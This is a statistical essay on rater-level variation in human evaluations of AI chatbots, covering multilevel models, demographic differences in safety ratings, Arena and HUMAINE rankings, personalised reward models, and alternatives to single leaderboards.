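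A small group with strong opposing views is especially easy to miss. Suppose 95% of raters prefer A by 0.5 logits, 5% prefer B by 1.5 logits, and one rater from the smaller group chooses B in 16 of 20 votes. A multilevel model that assumes normally distributed preferences, even with the correct mean and variance, gives an 89% probability that this rater prefers B. It also estimates that the rater chooses A about 40% of the time, when the true rate is 18%. A latent-class model with the correct two groups gives a 99% probability that the rater prefers B. An analyst who flags only raters above 95% would find this rater with the second model but not with the first.

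Pooling can be even stronger if the model underestimates the spread between raters, which can happen with few raters, few votes or a prior that strongly favours small differences. If it estimates the spread as zero, every rater gets the average ranking. Rouder and Haaf caution that when model comparison favours the common-effect model, the study may have had too few trials to detect individual differences. They recommend at least 100 trials per person in each condition. A typical user in *Personalized Benchmarking* cast only about one vote for every three pairs of systems, so a multilevel model would return nearly the average preference on most pairs.

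An analyst can test whether the model would detect real dissenters by adding artificial ones to the simulation of raters who agree. For example, the analyst could reverse the order of two systems for 10% of the simulated raters, keep each rater's number of votes the same, and fit the model again. If the model detects only one in ten of the artificial dissenters, finding none in the real data is very weak evidence that none exist.

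## What rater-level studies of AI outputs have found

Few studies of AI outputs have collected enough judgements from each person to separate lasting preferences from noise. The study with the most data per person measured how strictly people judge a single chatbot, not which of several systems they prefer. Most studies that compare many systems have collected very few judgements from each rater.

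### Severity in chatbot safety ratings

For their 2023 paper on chatbot safety, Homan and colleagues analysed 252 raters' judgements of 1,340 conversations, with each rater judging about 400 on average (101,286 rater-conversation pairs in total). In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 to 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on harm, bias, misinformation and similar topics. The overall judgement was "unsafe" if any of a rater's answers was "unsafe", and "unsure" if none was "unsafe" but at least one was "unsure".

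The researchers collected the data in three rounds. In the first two, each rater judged some of 990 conversations. The third used a crossed design, in which 104 raters all judged the same 350 conversations.

Their simplest model was an ordinal one with a probit link, fitted in brms:

rating ~ 1 + (1 | rater) + (1 | conversation)

The model includes a term for each rater's severity and one for each conversation's general level of danger. These two terms explained 58.8% of the variation on the underlying scale (conditional R²). Adding the collection round and the rater's race, gender, age and education raised this to 60.4%, and adding interactions between race and the other variables left it at 60.4%.

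Each rater's own term already includes whatever that rater's age or race contributes, so demographic variables can add very little to the total. The small increase therefore doesn't show that demographics are unimportant. A more informative measure is how much raters still differ after the model accounts for their demographics.

The supplementary tables list standard deviations of 2.329 for raters and 2.439 for conversations in the simplest model. These appear to be exponentials of the real values, because the same tables include a correlation whose interval extends to 1.384, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. Their logarithms, 0.85 and 0.89, imply an R² of about 0.60, close to the reported 0.588, while the printed values would imply 0.92.

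| Terms in the model | Rater SD | Conversation SD | Conditional R² | Predictive fit (ELPD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater and conversation | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.588 | −56,412 |
| Plus demographics and round | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.604 | −47,374 |
| Plus interactions with race | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.604 | −47,349 |

The rating therefore depends almost as much on the rater as on the conversation. The average rater calls a typical conversation unsafe about 17% of the time. A rater one standard deviation stricter does so 45% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient does so 4% of the time. The true spread may be wider, because the researchers excluded some raters partly for disagreeing unusually often.

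The large apparent improvement in predictions from adding demographics, shown in the last column of the table, is probably due to missing rows. ELPD estimates how well a model predicts ratings it hasn't seen, and values closer to zero are better. But it is a sum over ratings, so it also moves towards zero when a model uses fewer of them. Forty-four raters, 17% of the total, did not report their race, and brms drops rows with missing values by default. The sum shrank by a similar proportion, 16%. The first model therefore can't be compared fairly with the other two.

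The second and third models use the same variables, so they were presumably fitted to the same rows of data. Interactions with race improved the fit by only 25 units across more than 80,000 ratings. Homan and colleagues say the two models have roughly the same predictive power.

### Group averages and the people in each group

Demographic groups can still differ substantially on average. In the model without interactions, South Asian raters were stricter than White raters by 1.12 units on the probit scale, which is more than the standard deviation between individuals. Part of this gap may be a difference between countries, because the researchers recruited in India and the United States but the model has no term for country. Women were stricter than men by 0.22 units, though the interval includes zero.

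These averages are a much weaker guide to how strict any one person is. Strictness has a standard deviation of 0.90 between raters with the same demographics, so a randomly chosen White rater has about a 19% chance of being stricter than a randomly chosen South Asian rater, other things being equal. A man has about a 43% chance of being stricter than a woman, so gender is almost useless for guessing how strict someone is.

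Even when the model includes interactions, the remaining standard deviation among raters in the same group is 0.81. If the average member of a group calls a conversation unsafe 17% of the time, a member one standard deviation stricter does so 44% of the time, and a member one standard deviation more lenient does so 4% of the time. The range among all raters is nearly the same.

Homan and colleagues open with a conversation in which a person proposed looking for a lynching tree and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but only 36% of the 25 White ones. Someone who predicted "unsafe" for every Black rater and not for any White rater would be right about 32 times out of 48, compared with 25 times for someone who predicted "unsafe" for all of them. Knowing a rater's race clearly improves the prediction here, but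 it is still wrong for a third of these raters, even though the researchers chose this conversation because it divided the groups.

The estimates for small groups are much less certain. Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the study had only ten Indigenous raters, and the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. The figure is also an exponentiated probit coefficient, which is not a ratio of probabilities or odds.

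The study also doesn't test how well demographics predict the ratings of someone the model has never seen. Its measure of fit leaves out one rating at a time, so the model can estimate how strict a rater is from their other ratings, about 400 on average. A fair test would leave out all of a rater's ratings and predict them from demographics alone.

### Whether raters order the conversations differently

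All the conversations came from the same chatbot, so the data cannot show a rater-by-system effect, but raters could still disagree about which conversations were worse. Experts had rated the harm in 656 of the conversations on a four-level scale from benign to extreme. Homan and colleagues fitted a model that gives each rater a slope, which measures how much more readily that rater calls a conversation unsafe as the expert rating rises.

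After taking logarithms again, the slopes average 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across raters. If they follow a normal distribution, fewer than 1 rater in 500 has a negative slope. Nearly all raters therefore agree with the experts about the direction, though some respond to harm more strongly than others. Giving each rater a separate slope improved the fit by 39 units, compared with 6 for adding interactions between race and the other variables. The paper gives no standard errors for these differences, but they suggest that raters vary in ways their demographic labels don't capture.

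Raters predictably agree that extreme harm is worse than mild harm. We can't infer from this that they would agree on which of two competent chatbots is better, because the difference in quality is much smaller.

### Age, ethnicity and politics in HUMAINE

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) compared 28 systems using judgments from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. In their framework, HUMAINE, each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed systems for at least three turns. Participants then chose the better system or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower criteria, including reasoning and communication style.

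The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. They analysed the answers with a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which extends Bradley-Terry to include ties:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

θ is a system's general strength, and ν sets how common ties are. For each system, u adds up three adjustments, one each for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined adjustment on the same scale as a single one. If η is 0.2, A wins about 1.5 times as often as B, since e^0.4 is 1.49.

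The model partially pools the adjustments across groups. The prior on their spread has a mean of only 1/12, so the model initially favors small differences between groups. After fitting it, Petrova and colleagues weighted the groups to match census data.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 systems. A system's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

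These are differences between groups. The model has no term for an individual, and the data couldn't support one. The 119,890 judgements came from 23,978 comparisons with five questions each, or 1.02 comparisons per participant, so at most 574 people judged more than one pair. The five answers about each pair don't help much because they all concern the same conversation. Someone who chose A on every question may consistently prefer A or may just have seen it give one good answer.

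HUMAINE collects one comparison per person, which avoids pseudoreplication. This makes it well suited to estimating averages in a broad population but poorly suited to finding raters who disagree with the majority.

### How far ranks move by chance

Petrova and colleagues don't report how much ranks would shift between groups with identical tastes, but a rough calculation suggests the shift wouldn't be negligible. A typical group supplied about 2,200 comparisons, so each of the 28 systems appeared about 157 times. A strength estimated from that group alone would have a standard error of about 0.16 logits. Noise of this size would move a system by about 2.4 places on average if the systems' true strengths have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and by about 1.3 places if the standard deviation is 1 logit.

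Partial pooling makes the shifts caused by noise smaller than this. Even so, the shifts of 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics are weak evidence that those groups want different things. The shift for age is about twice as large, and the age groups weren't much smaller than the others, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the model pools less strongly where it finds more variation, so it removes less of the noise for age. Simulating votes from groups with identical tastes and fitting the same model to them would show how much noise remains.

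When systems have nearly equal scores, small real differences can also move them several places in the ranking. With 28 systems and a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, neighbouring systems in the middle of the ranking are about 0.045 logits apart. A system that rises 2.8 places there has gained about 0.13 logits, which would raise a 50% win rate to 53%. Gaps are usually wider at the top, so Magistral's fall among older people probably reflects a larger change. But its overall score was close to those of Grok 4 and Grok 3, so some of its fall could come from small differences among the three.

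The age difference may also come from differences in topic rather than taste, because participants chose what to talk about. The researchers classified the topics, so it should be possible to compare age groups within a topic.

Ranks also changed with the question raters were asked. Grok 3 came second on reasoning but eighth on communication style, while Magistral came second on how smoothly the conversation flowed and twelfth on trust, ethics and safety. Two people who agreed about each quality could still prefer different systems if one cared more about reasoning and the other about style. HUMAINE can't show how many people differ in this way, because estimating what each person cares about would take several comparisons from them.

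### Arena votes in 116 languages

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* covers about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 systems in 116 languages. It compares rankings by language with the global one and reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each is matched by another person's opposite vote on the same two systems. (The abstract gives the share as nearly two-thirds.) The researchers treat this as a sign that the global ranking hides conflicting opinions.

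Cancelled votes aren't good evidence of conflicting opinions. If A beats B in 64 votes out of 100, B's 36 wins cancel 36 of A's, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel. The same split could occur even if every voter preferred A on 64% of prompts. Arena also tends to pair systems of similar strength, which leads to closer results and more cancelled votes.

The researchers also report that the top 50 systems on Arena's website in May 2026 were within 50 points of each other. They convert this gap to a 0.53 probability that the first system beats the fiftieth, but on Arena's scale it should be 0.57. With either figure, systems this close will easily change places, because adjacent systems are about one point apart on average and a 14-point lead gives a win rate of only 52%.

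This matters for the study's most striking results. The global top five systems moved by 5 to 14 places on average in rankings for separate language families, and Grok 4 came last of the 52 systems in the Afro-Asiatic ranking. The researchers included any group with at least 50 votes, so some groups were small. With 50 votes, each of the 52 systems appears only about twice, so some Bradley-Terry estimates can become infinite.

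The scores in the language rankings had a spread up to 100 times greater than in the global ranking, which could also be because the language groups had few votes. Random groups of votes had much smaller spreads, which would be strong evidence of real differences between languages if the random groups were as small as the language groups. The researchers also compared the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them, which favours the rankings with fewer votes.

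The researchers propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. A set covers a vote if at least one of its rankings gives the winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. But this rule uses the most favourable ranking for each vote, chosen after the result is known. A set containing one ranking and its exact reverse would cover nearly every vote between systems that are far apart, even if voters had flipped coins. To show that five rankings serve people better, the researchers would have to assign each person to a ranking before seeing the votes being predicted.

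They could not do this because the released data don't identify voters, so they treat each vote as if it came from a different user. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses the same release and also has to rely on the language of the prompt as its only group label. Language may be a poor guide to taste. If a system writes bad Polish, Polish speakers will vote against it even if they want the same things as English speakers.

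The missing identifiers also make it harder to explain some unusual votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines how Arena votes depart from what a single score per system would predict when some of the systems are closely related. Voters may differ in how much they like features that related systems share, or similarity may affect how a person chooses in a single vote. The paper notes that Arena data can't separate these explanations.

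### More judgements from each person

Researchers have started to publish datasets that record more about each rater. PRISM, from 2024, was an early attempt to collect individual feedback on chatbots from a varied group of people. Its median participant completed six conversations. If each conversation produced one vote between the same two systems, the standard error of that person's estimated preference would be about 20 percentage points.

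*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment, whose median annotator completed 26 conversations. The same calculation gives a standard error of about 10 points, which is still too large to establish most individual reversals but small enough to estimate how much people vary if there are many raters. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so an analyst can compare raters on the same answers. The dataset covers Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi as well as English.

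Its designers also used negatively correlated sampling, which generates a set of deliberately different answers. They argue that ordinary sampling produces answers so similar that raters have little chance to reveal their preferences. For example, votes can show that one rater prefers brief replies and another prefers detailed ones only if both raters see both kinds. Such data are useful for studying preferences between kinds of answer. They are less useful for studying preferences between systems, because a person who prefers brief answers may still rank today's leading systems in the usual order if all of them tend to be long-winded.

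A much smaller study, Miletić and Falk's *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), suggests that some raters' preferences may run opposite to the average. It asked 20 language-processing researchers to compare paragraphs from scientific papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. Each person judged 20 pairs, and two people judged each pair. On average, they found the polished versions clearer and more exciting and slightly preferred them for authenticity, but there was no reliable difference in trustworthiness. Some individuals clearly favoured the human versions for trustworthiness and authenticity, while others strongly favoured the polished ones.

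With 20 judgements each, some of this could be luck. A rater with no preference has about a 4% chance of choosing the same side at least 15 times out of 20, so one such rater in a group of 20 would not be surprising. The raters also saw mostly different paragraphs, and GPT-3.5 may have improved some more than others. Miletić and Falk did not fit a model with a term for each rater. They asked about each quality with two statements, so a useful first step would be to check whether each rater's preference was the same on both. Both answers would still concern the same paragraphs, however.

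### Predicting individual votes

*Personalized Benchmarking* gave each Arena user a separate ranking but could not show how much of the variation was noise. Personalised reward models provide a better test because researchers can check them against held-out votes. A reward model scores an answer to a prompt. A pooled model gives that answer the same score for every user, while a personalised one adjusts the score using a few of the user's earlier choices.

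In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared methods for predicting users' choices on the older Arena data, which do identify users and which *Personalized Benchmarking* also used. After removing ties and setting aside the last fifth of each user's votes for testing, they kept the 38 users with at least 25 votes left for training. They trained on 25 votes each from half of the users, then adapted the model to the other half using 12 votes each. They also tested the methods on votes from 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, using 100 votes from each person in the first half and 50 from each in the second. The table shows the share of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over both halves.

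| Method | Uses the person's own votes? | Arena, 38 users | Reddit, 40 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a ready-made reward model | No | 78.6% | 64.5% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | No | 79.2% | 63.8% |
| GPO | Yes | 78.6% | 64.2% |
| MRM | Yes | 78.9% | 69.9% |
| LoRe | Yes | 79.8% | 66.8% |
| PerSPL | Yes, plus unlabelled answers | 82.0% | 70.4% |

On Arena, a pooled model with no information about the individual rater predicted 79% of votes correctly, and three of the personalised methods were within 1 point of it. Two others, VPL and PAL, did far worse, at 63% and 58%, but they used smaller and older language models. Only PerSPL clearly improved on the pooled model, by 2.8 points, or about 16 of the 571 test votes.

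PerSPL also had an advantage over the other methods because it scores thousands of extra unlabelled answers, predicts which ones each user would like, and trains on its high-confidence predictions. The extra answers could improve its general model of a good answer as well as its model of each user. The confidence intervals that Xu and colleagues report for its lead over LoRe exclude zero, but they come from five runs with the same 38 people. They measure how much the lead varies with the training run and the way the users are divided, but they don't show how much it would vary with different users.

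Personalisation helped more on the Reddit data than on Arena. When Xu and colleagues removed PerSPL's extra answers and the accompanying adjustment, it still predicted about 69.6% of choices, nearly 6 percentage points more than the pooled model. People had supplied more votes in the Reddit data, which may explain the larger gain.

Even this gain may come from differences in training. The stripped-down PerSPL uses the same basic design and votes as LoRe but did nearly 3 points better, so training details alone can make a difference as large as PerSPL's whole lead on Arena. The pooled model may have been poorly trained, since its Reddit results varied widely between runs and were on average slightly worse than those of Skywork, which had no training on these votes. A fairer comparison would train PerSPL's own design with a single set of weights for everyone.

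Personalisation also helped when Xu and colleagues tested it with simulated users on two other datasets. But they had built those users to have different tastes, so this shows that the methods can find such differences, not that real people have them.

If the gain on real votes does come from personalisation, some people must rank certain pairs of answers in the opposite order from most raters. A prediction counts as correct if the model scores the chosen answer higher, so a personalised model can be right more often only by predicting a different winner for some people. Learning that someone prefers the same answer more or less strongly than others do wouldn't change the predicted winner. However, people who disagree about individual answers may still agree about the systems that wrote them. Someone who consistently prefers shorter summaries will sometimes disagree with the majority about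 which summary is better, but may still rank the systems in the same order.

### Evidence for each kind of difference

The studies differ most in how much they collected from each person, and this largely determines what they can detect.

| Study or dataset | Judgements per person | Kind of difference it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Homan and colleagues | About 400 | Severity, and response to greater harm |
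| Petrova and colleagues | About 1 comparison | Average preferences of age, ethnic and political groups |
| *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* | Unknown | Average preferences by language |
| Miletić and Falk | 20 pairs | Very strong individual preferences |
| Community Alignment | 26 conversations (median) | How much people vary in the answers they like |
| Xu and colleagues | 12 to 100 training votes | Whether a person's past choices help predict new ones |

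There is strong evidence that raters differ in severity, or how harshly they score. But a rater's severity cancels out when they compare two systems, so even large differences in severity don't imply that raters would rank the systems differently.

Groups probably differ in their average preferences too. The best-supported case is age in HUMAINE. The language differences on Arena are hard to separate from the effects of small samples and the systems' uneven command of each language. If group averages differ, some individuals must have different preferences, but the averages don't show how much preferences vary within each group. In the safety ratings, the variation within groups was almost as large as the variation across the whole panel.

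The evidence is weakest for individual rank reversals, where a person would put two AI systems in the opposite order from the aggregate. The Reddit predictions suggest that some people consistently prefer answers that the majority would reject, as do Miletić and Falk's ratings. Neither study estimates how many people would reverse the ranking of two systems.

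## Explaining, reporting and using rater differences

A multilevel model can show that a rater probably prefers a different system than the average rater does, but not why. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three broad sources of disagreement: poor task design or careless work, ambiguous material, and differences in perspective. An evaluator has to be more specific about the cause, because a strict rater, a bored rater and an expert need to be handled differently.

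In the earlier example, one rater's 200 judgements favoured system B by an average of 0.4 points, while the average rater favoured system A by 0.4. After partial pooling, there was a 99% chance that this rater really preferred B. We will call this person Rater 17 and assume that all 60 raters on the panel scored both systems' answers to the same 200 prompts from 1 to 7. Half the prompts were about medication and half about everyday matters.

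### Why a rater departs from the aggregate

| Possible reason | What the data should show | Rater 17's results |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Similarly low scores for every system | Scores 1.1 points below the panel's on average, but B still ahead after correction |
| Inattention | A gap near zero, inconsistent repeats, mistakes on obvious pairs | Same choice in 17 of 20 repeats, no mistakes on 10 obvious pairs |
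| Misread instructions | The same wrong rule applied throughout, until someone explains the task again | Describes the task correctly and uses the scale the right way round |
| Different topics | No departure when everyone judges the same prompts | Still departs on shared prompts |
| Greater expertise | A departure mainly in one subject, where independent checks support the rater | Prefers B by 1.2 on medication, but A by 0.4 on everyday matters |
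| Different taste | A departure that remains when both answers are equally sound | Prefers A by 0.3 on equally sound medication answers |

The evaluator should first check that the rater answered enough questions. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator's apparent disagreement with the others came largely from having named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. The study advises keeping "no emotion" separate from a missing answer, rather than simply excluding such an annotator.

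Rater 17 answered everything and was strict, giving A an average of 3.9 and B an average of 4.3, compared with the panel's 5.4 and 5.0. Adding 1.1 points to all of Rater 17's scores raises the averages to 5.0 and 5.4, which still puts B ahead, so strictness doesn't explain why this rater reversed the panel's ranking.

Inattention doesn't explain it either. Random scores would produce an average gap near zero, but −0.4 is almost three standard errors below zero. Someone choosing at random would repeat at least 17 of 20 earlier choices only about once in 800 attempts.

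Inattention often gets worse as the work goes on. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political texts in Setswana, a southern African language. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" in every batch, which the study attributes to ambiguity in the texts. In later batches they also confused all the other labels more often, which it attributes partly to labelling without paying attention. Rater 17's average gap was −0.5 in the first hundred prompts and −0.3 in the second hundred, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

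Asking raters to highlight the words behind their judgements can show whether they misread the material. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used this test on posts that some annotators called hateful and others called merely offensive. For each pair of annotators who chose different labels, it divided the number of words both highlighted by the number either highlighted. This overlap was at least 0.3 in 73% of the pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The study concludes that annotators had noticed the same evidence but set different thresholds. The overlap is good evidence that they read the posts properly, but someone who misunderstood the definition of hate speech could also highlight the same words.

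On the medication questions, Rater 17 highlights doses and drug interactions, while the others highlight clear layouts and reassuring summaries. Rater 17 may be an expert or may have misunderstood what to judge. To find out, the evaluator asks a pharmacist who hasn't seen the ratings to check all 100 pairs of medication answers. In 40 pairs, the pharmacist finds a serious error only in A's answer, and in five, only in B's. Rater 17 preferred the answer without the serious error in 41 of those 45 pairs, while the average rater did in 19.

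On the other 55 pairs, Rater 17 preferred A by 0.3 points, much like everyone else. The best explanation is therefore that Rater 17 knows more about medication, not that this rater likes a different kind of answer.

### Choosing a response

Correcting for severity makes sense when a rater is equally strict with everything and raters judged different mixes of systems. It wouldn't change Rater 17's preference, and it could distort the scores. Suppose Rater 17 is 0.5 points stricter than the panel on everyday questions and 1.7 points stricter on medication. Adding 1.1 to all of this rater's scores would put the everyday scores 0.6 above the panel's and leave the medication scores 0.6 below. The extra strictness on medication reflects real errors, so removing it would discard useful information. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* similarly warns that a rater's severity may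 not be constant across the things they judge.

Giving a rater less weight makes sense when their judgements are noisy. If one rater's random errors have twice the standard deviation of another's, the first should get a quarter of the second's weight. The evaluator should measure this noise from repeated judgements, not from disagreement with the majority. If the weights are based on agreement, like the ability scores of Liu and colleagues, the evaluator can't use them to tell a careless rater from a sincere dissenter.

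A model may be able to separate disagreement between groups from carelessness if it includes each rater's group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group has its own correct label for every item, and that each rater either gives that label or answers carelessly. In a simulation of 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label for everyone.

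This method needs more labels per item when a group is small. In simulations where the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy took more than 15. The simulated raters also behaved as the model assumes, whereas real members of a group often disagree with one another. If the evaluator grouped raters by age or gender, Rater 17 would still look unreliable. Grouping them by profession might help, but only if the panel included enough pharmacists.

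Retraining is justified when a task has a right rule and a rater has applied the wrong one. But it takes time, and it may teach raters to agree with the evaluator rather than judge well. The evaluator can first ask raters to explain their disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators sorted their disagreements into errors, subjective differences and compatible answers that could both be correct. Their answers were originally identical for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, so more training probably wouldn't have removed them.

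Excluding a rater is harder to justify. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated videos, checked rater quality with four signals, including constant scores, identical scores on every question about a video, and distance from other raters' scores. It removed raters only when several signals were abnormal, and never for distance alone, but the panel still shrank from 459 raters to 352.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports a riskier exclusion. The researchers removed a Chinese-to-English rater who had marked far more errors than the others (2.28 standard deviations above the average) and whose scores had an unusual distribution. This rater may have been careless or too strict, but may also have found errors that the others missed. The researchers could have asked a second translator to check a sample of the extra errors before deciding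 whether to exclude the rater.

An average can hide an expert's view even when the expert is on the panel. If the other 59 raters prefer A by 0.40 points on medication and Rater 17 prefers B by 1.2, including Rater 17 lowers the average only to 0.37. Asking an expert to check the answers is expensive, and experts make mistakes too, but it is the only response that deals with the problem here. The evaluator should use the pharmacist's findings to judge A's medication answers and have a second pharmacist check the most serious ones.

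A separate view of the results, such as a second ranking, is justified when a difference in taste lasts and enough raters share it. If a third of raters consistently preferred short answers, a ranking for them would be useful, but its order would be less certain because it would rest on fewer judgements.

### Reporting the result

A conventional leaderboard would show the panel's results as "1. System A, 5.4; 2. System B, 5.0". The table below reports the same invented data more fully. As before, raters' personal gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and half of the remaining variance comes from the prompts.

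| Result | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's average lead on the seven-point scale | 0.40 points | 0.17 to 0.63 |
| Standard deviation of raters' personal gaps | 0.50 points | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Raters who prefer A | 79% | 62% to 90% |
| Raters who prefer B | 21% | 10% to 38% |
| Raters who prefer B by more than half a point | 4% | 1% to 11% |

The leaderboard line and the table both show that A leads on average. The table also shows that about one rater in five prefers B, though few strongly prefer it. Someone choosing between A and B for general use can see that A is a reasonable choice, and that most people who prefer B would lose less than half a point by using A.

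The interval for the share of raters who prefer B is wide mainly because A's average lead is uncertain. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 200 prompts, so adding prompts would narrow the interval more than adding raters would.

The report should also say that a pharmacist found serious errors in 40 of A's medication answers and none in B's answers to the same questions. A hospital needs that fact more than any of the averages. The table can't show it, because the scores only show that the pharmacist, Rater 17, is one of the people who prefer B.

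This format follows the reporting advice of Davis and colleagues. They could list the share of people who ranked the charts in each possible order because there were only four chart types. Ten systems can be ranked in more than 3.6 million orders, so an evaluator would instead have to report how raters ordered the most important pairs, or the share of raters who put each system first.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends reporting how widely labels vary as well as how often raters agree, and describing the raters' training and interface. Listing any excluded raters and giving the main results with and without them is also useful.

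### Leaderboards for mixed populations

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a leaderboard whose top places represent large groups of users, not just the average user. They adapt a rule from committee elections called local stability. For the top k systems, it requires that

share of users who prefer system x to all of the top k ≤ 1/k

for every system x outside the top k. A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every value of k. For example, no more than a quarter of users may prefer the same excluded system to all of the top four.

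Bradley-Terry breaks this rule in their example, where 60% of people rank six systems from A to F and the rest rank them from F to A. Its top three are A, B and C, but 40% of people prefer F to all three, which exceeds the limit of one third. Moving F into the top three alongside A fixes the problem, because everyone's favourite is then included.

The rule doesn't restrict which system comes first, because the limit for k = 1 is 100%. A ranking that put F first and A second would also be stable, even though 60% of people like F least. A company can therefore use local stability to choose a shortlist, but not to decide which single system to offer.

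Haghtalab and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users based on Arena data. They took the top 20 systems and created a cluster of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each cluster's typical ranking was the Bradley-Terry ranking for that category, and individual users varied around it. When users varied little within clusters, the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking broke the rule for both the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it broke the rule only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it never did. Two rankings from the researchers' own methods were stable in every case.

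The simulation shows that a leaderboard can leave out a large group when each person asks about only one kind of task. Many people use the same system for code, letters and recipes, so real users may not fall into such separate groups. Some of the differences between the category rankings may also be noise.

The method's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than its simulated performance. For a full ranking, the guarantee only limits the excluded share to roughly 64/k, which is above 100% for a leaderboard of 20 systems and so is no limit at all. The method also has to use each user's earlier answers to choose which systems that user compares next, so Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't apply it directly to Arena's existing votes.

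Maximal lotteries, another idea from voting theory, assign each system a probability instead of a rank. Let M_ij be the share of votes that system i wins against system j, minus the share it loses. A set of probabilities p is a maximal lottery if, for every system j,

Σ_i p_i M_ij ≥ 0.

A system drawn from the maximal lottery will win at least half its votes, on average, against any system. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the lottery gives each a probability of one third. Any ranking would have to place some system above one that usually beats it. Adding copies of a system only divides its probability among the copies, so a developer can't distort the result by entering many similar versions.

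A maximal lottery doesn't necessarily protect minorities. If one system beats every other, even with only 51% of the votes, it gets a probability of 1. In the crowd split between A-to-F and F-to-A, the lottery would always choose A.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* therefore proposes robust lotteries, which maximize the win rate in the worst-served group. Suppose one group always prefers A to B and another always prefers B to A. Choosing A every time gives a win rate of zero against B in the second group. Choosing each system half the time gives a win rate of at least 25% in both groups, the most any lottery can guarantee.

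The researchers tested both lotteries on 37,109 Arena votes, grouped by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The standard lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust one split the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, the robust lottery did better than the standard one in the worst-served language and slightly worse in the best-served ones. Win rates were lower on held-out votes than on the votes used to fit the lotteries, by about 6 percentage points for the standard lottery and about 2 for the robust one.

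They found a similar trade-off in Petrova and colleagues' HUMAINE dataset, using 15 systems and grouping people by ethnicity. Making the lottery more robust improved its results on held-out votes from the groups it had served worst, but modestly worsened them for the groups it had served best. The smallest group supplied only 1,392 votes across 105 pairs of systems, or about 13 per pair, so estimates of its preferences are uncertain.

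The Arena evidence for strong disagreement between languages is also weak. For the five most divisive pairs of systems, two different languages drawn at random in proportion to their votes would favour opposite systems 42% to 47% of the time. But the researchers picked these pairs out of 253 because they were the most divisive, and some of the languages' preferences came from as few as five votes. In four of the five pairs, English favoured one system and the other three languages favoured the other. If two systems were equally popular in every language, that pattern would occur by chance one time in eight.

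A lottery is also an odd way to serve people with lasting preferences. With the 50–50 lottery, everyone in the two opposed groups would get their less preferred system half the time. If a company can afford to run both systems, it should let people choose. The lottery is then mainly useful for deciding which systems to offer.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents an interactive version of Arena's leaderboard that lets readers change the ranking by selecting and weighting types of prompt. This helps people who ask about different topics, but not those whose taste differs from that of other people asking the same questions, because the votes for each type of prompt still come from everyone.

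### The case for one ranking

A single ranking is easy to understand and shows which system leads. Publishing many rankings makes it easier for developers to advertise only the favourable ones. If five equally good systems were ranked separately for each of HUMAINE's 22 demographic groups, each system would lead about four of the rankings by chance.

Pooling also reduces noise. Suppose 10,000 people each vote once between A and B, and 500 of them write in Polish. A's overall win rate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, while its win rate among Polish prompts has a standard error of 2.2. Unless Polish speakers' true preference differs from the average by more than about 2 points, the overall figure will usually be the better estimate for them. Individual users supply far fewer votes, so their preferences must differ from the average by much more before a personal ranking is more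 accurate. Noise from having so few votes per user is the main weakness of the separate rankings in *Personalized Benchmarking*. Partial pooling is a compromise between separate rankings and a single one.

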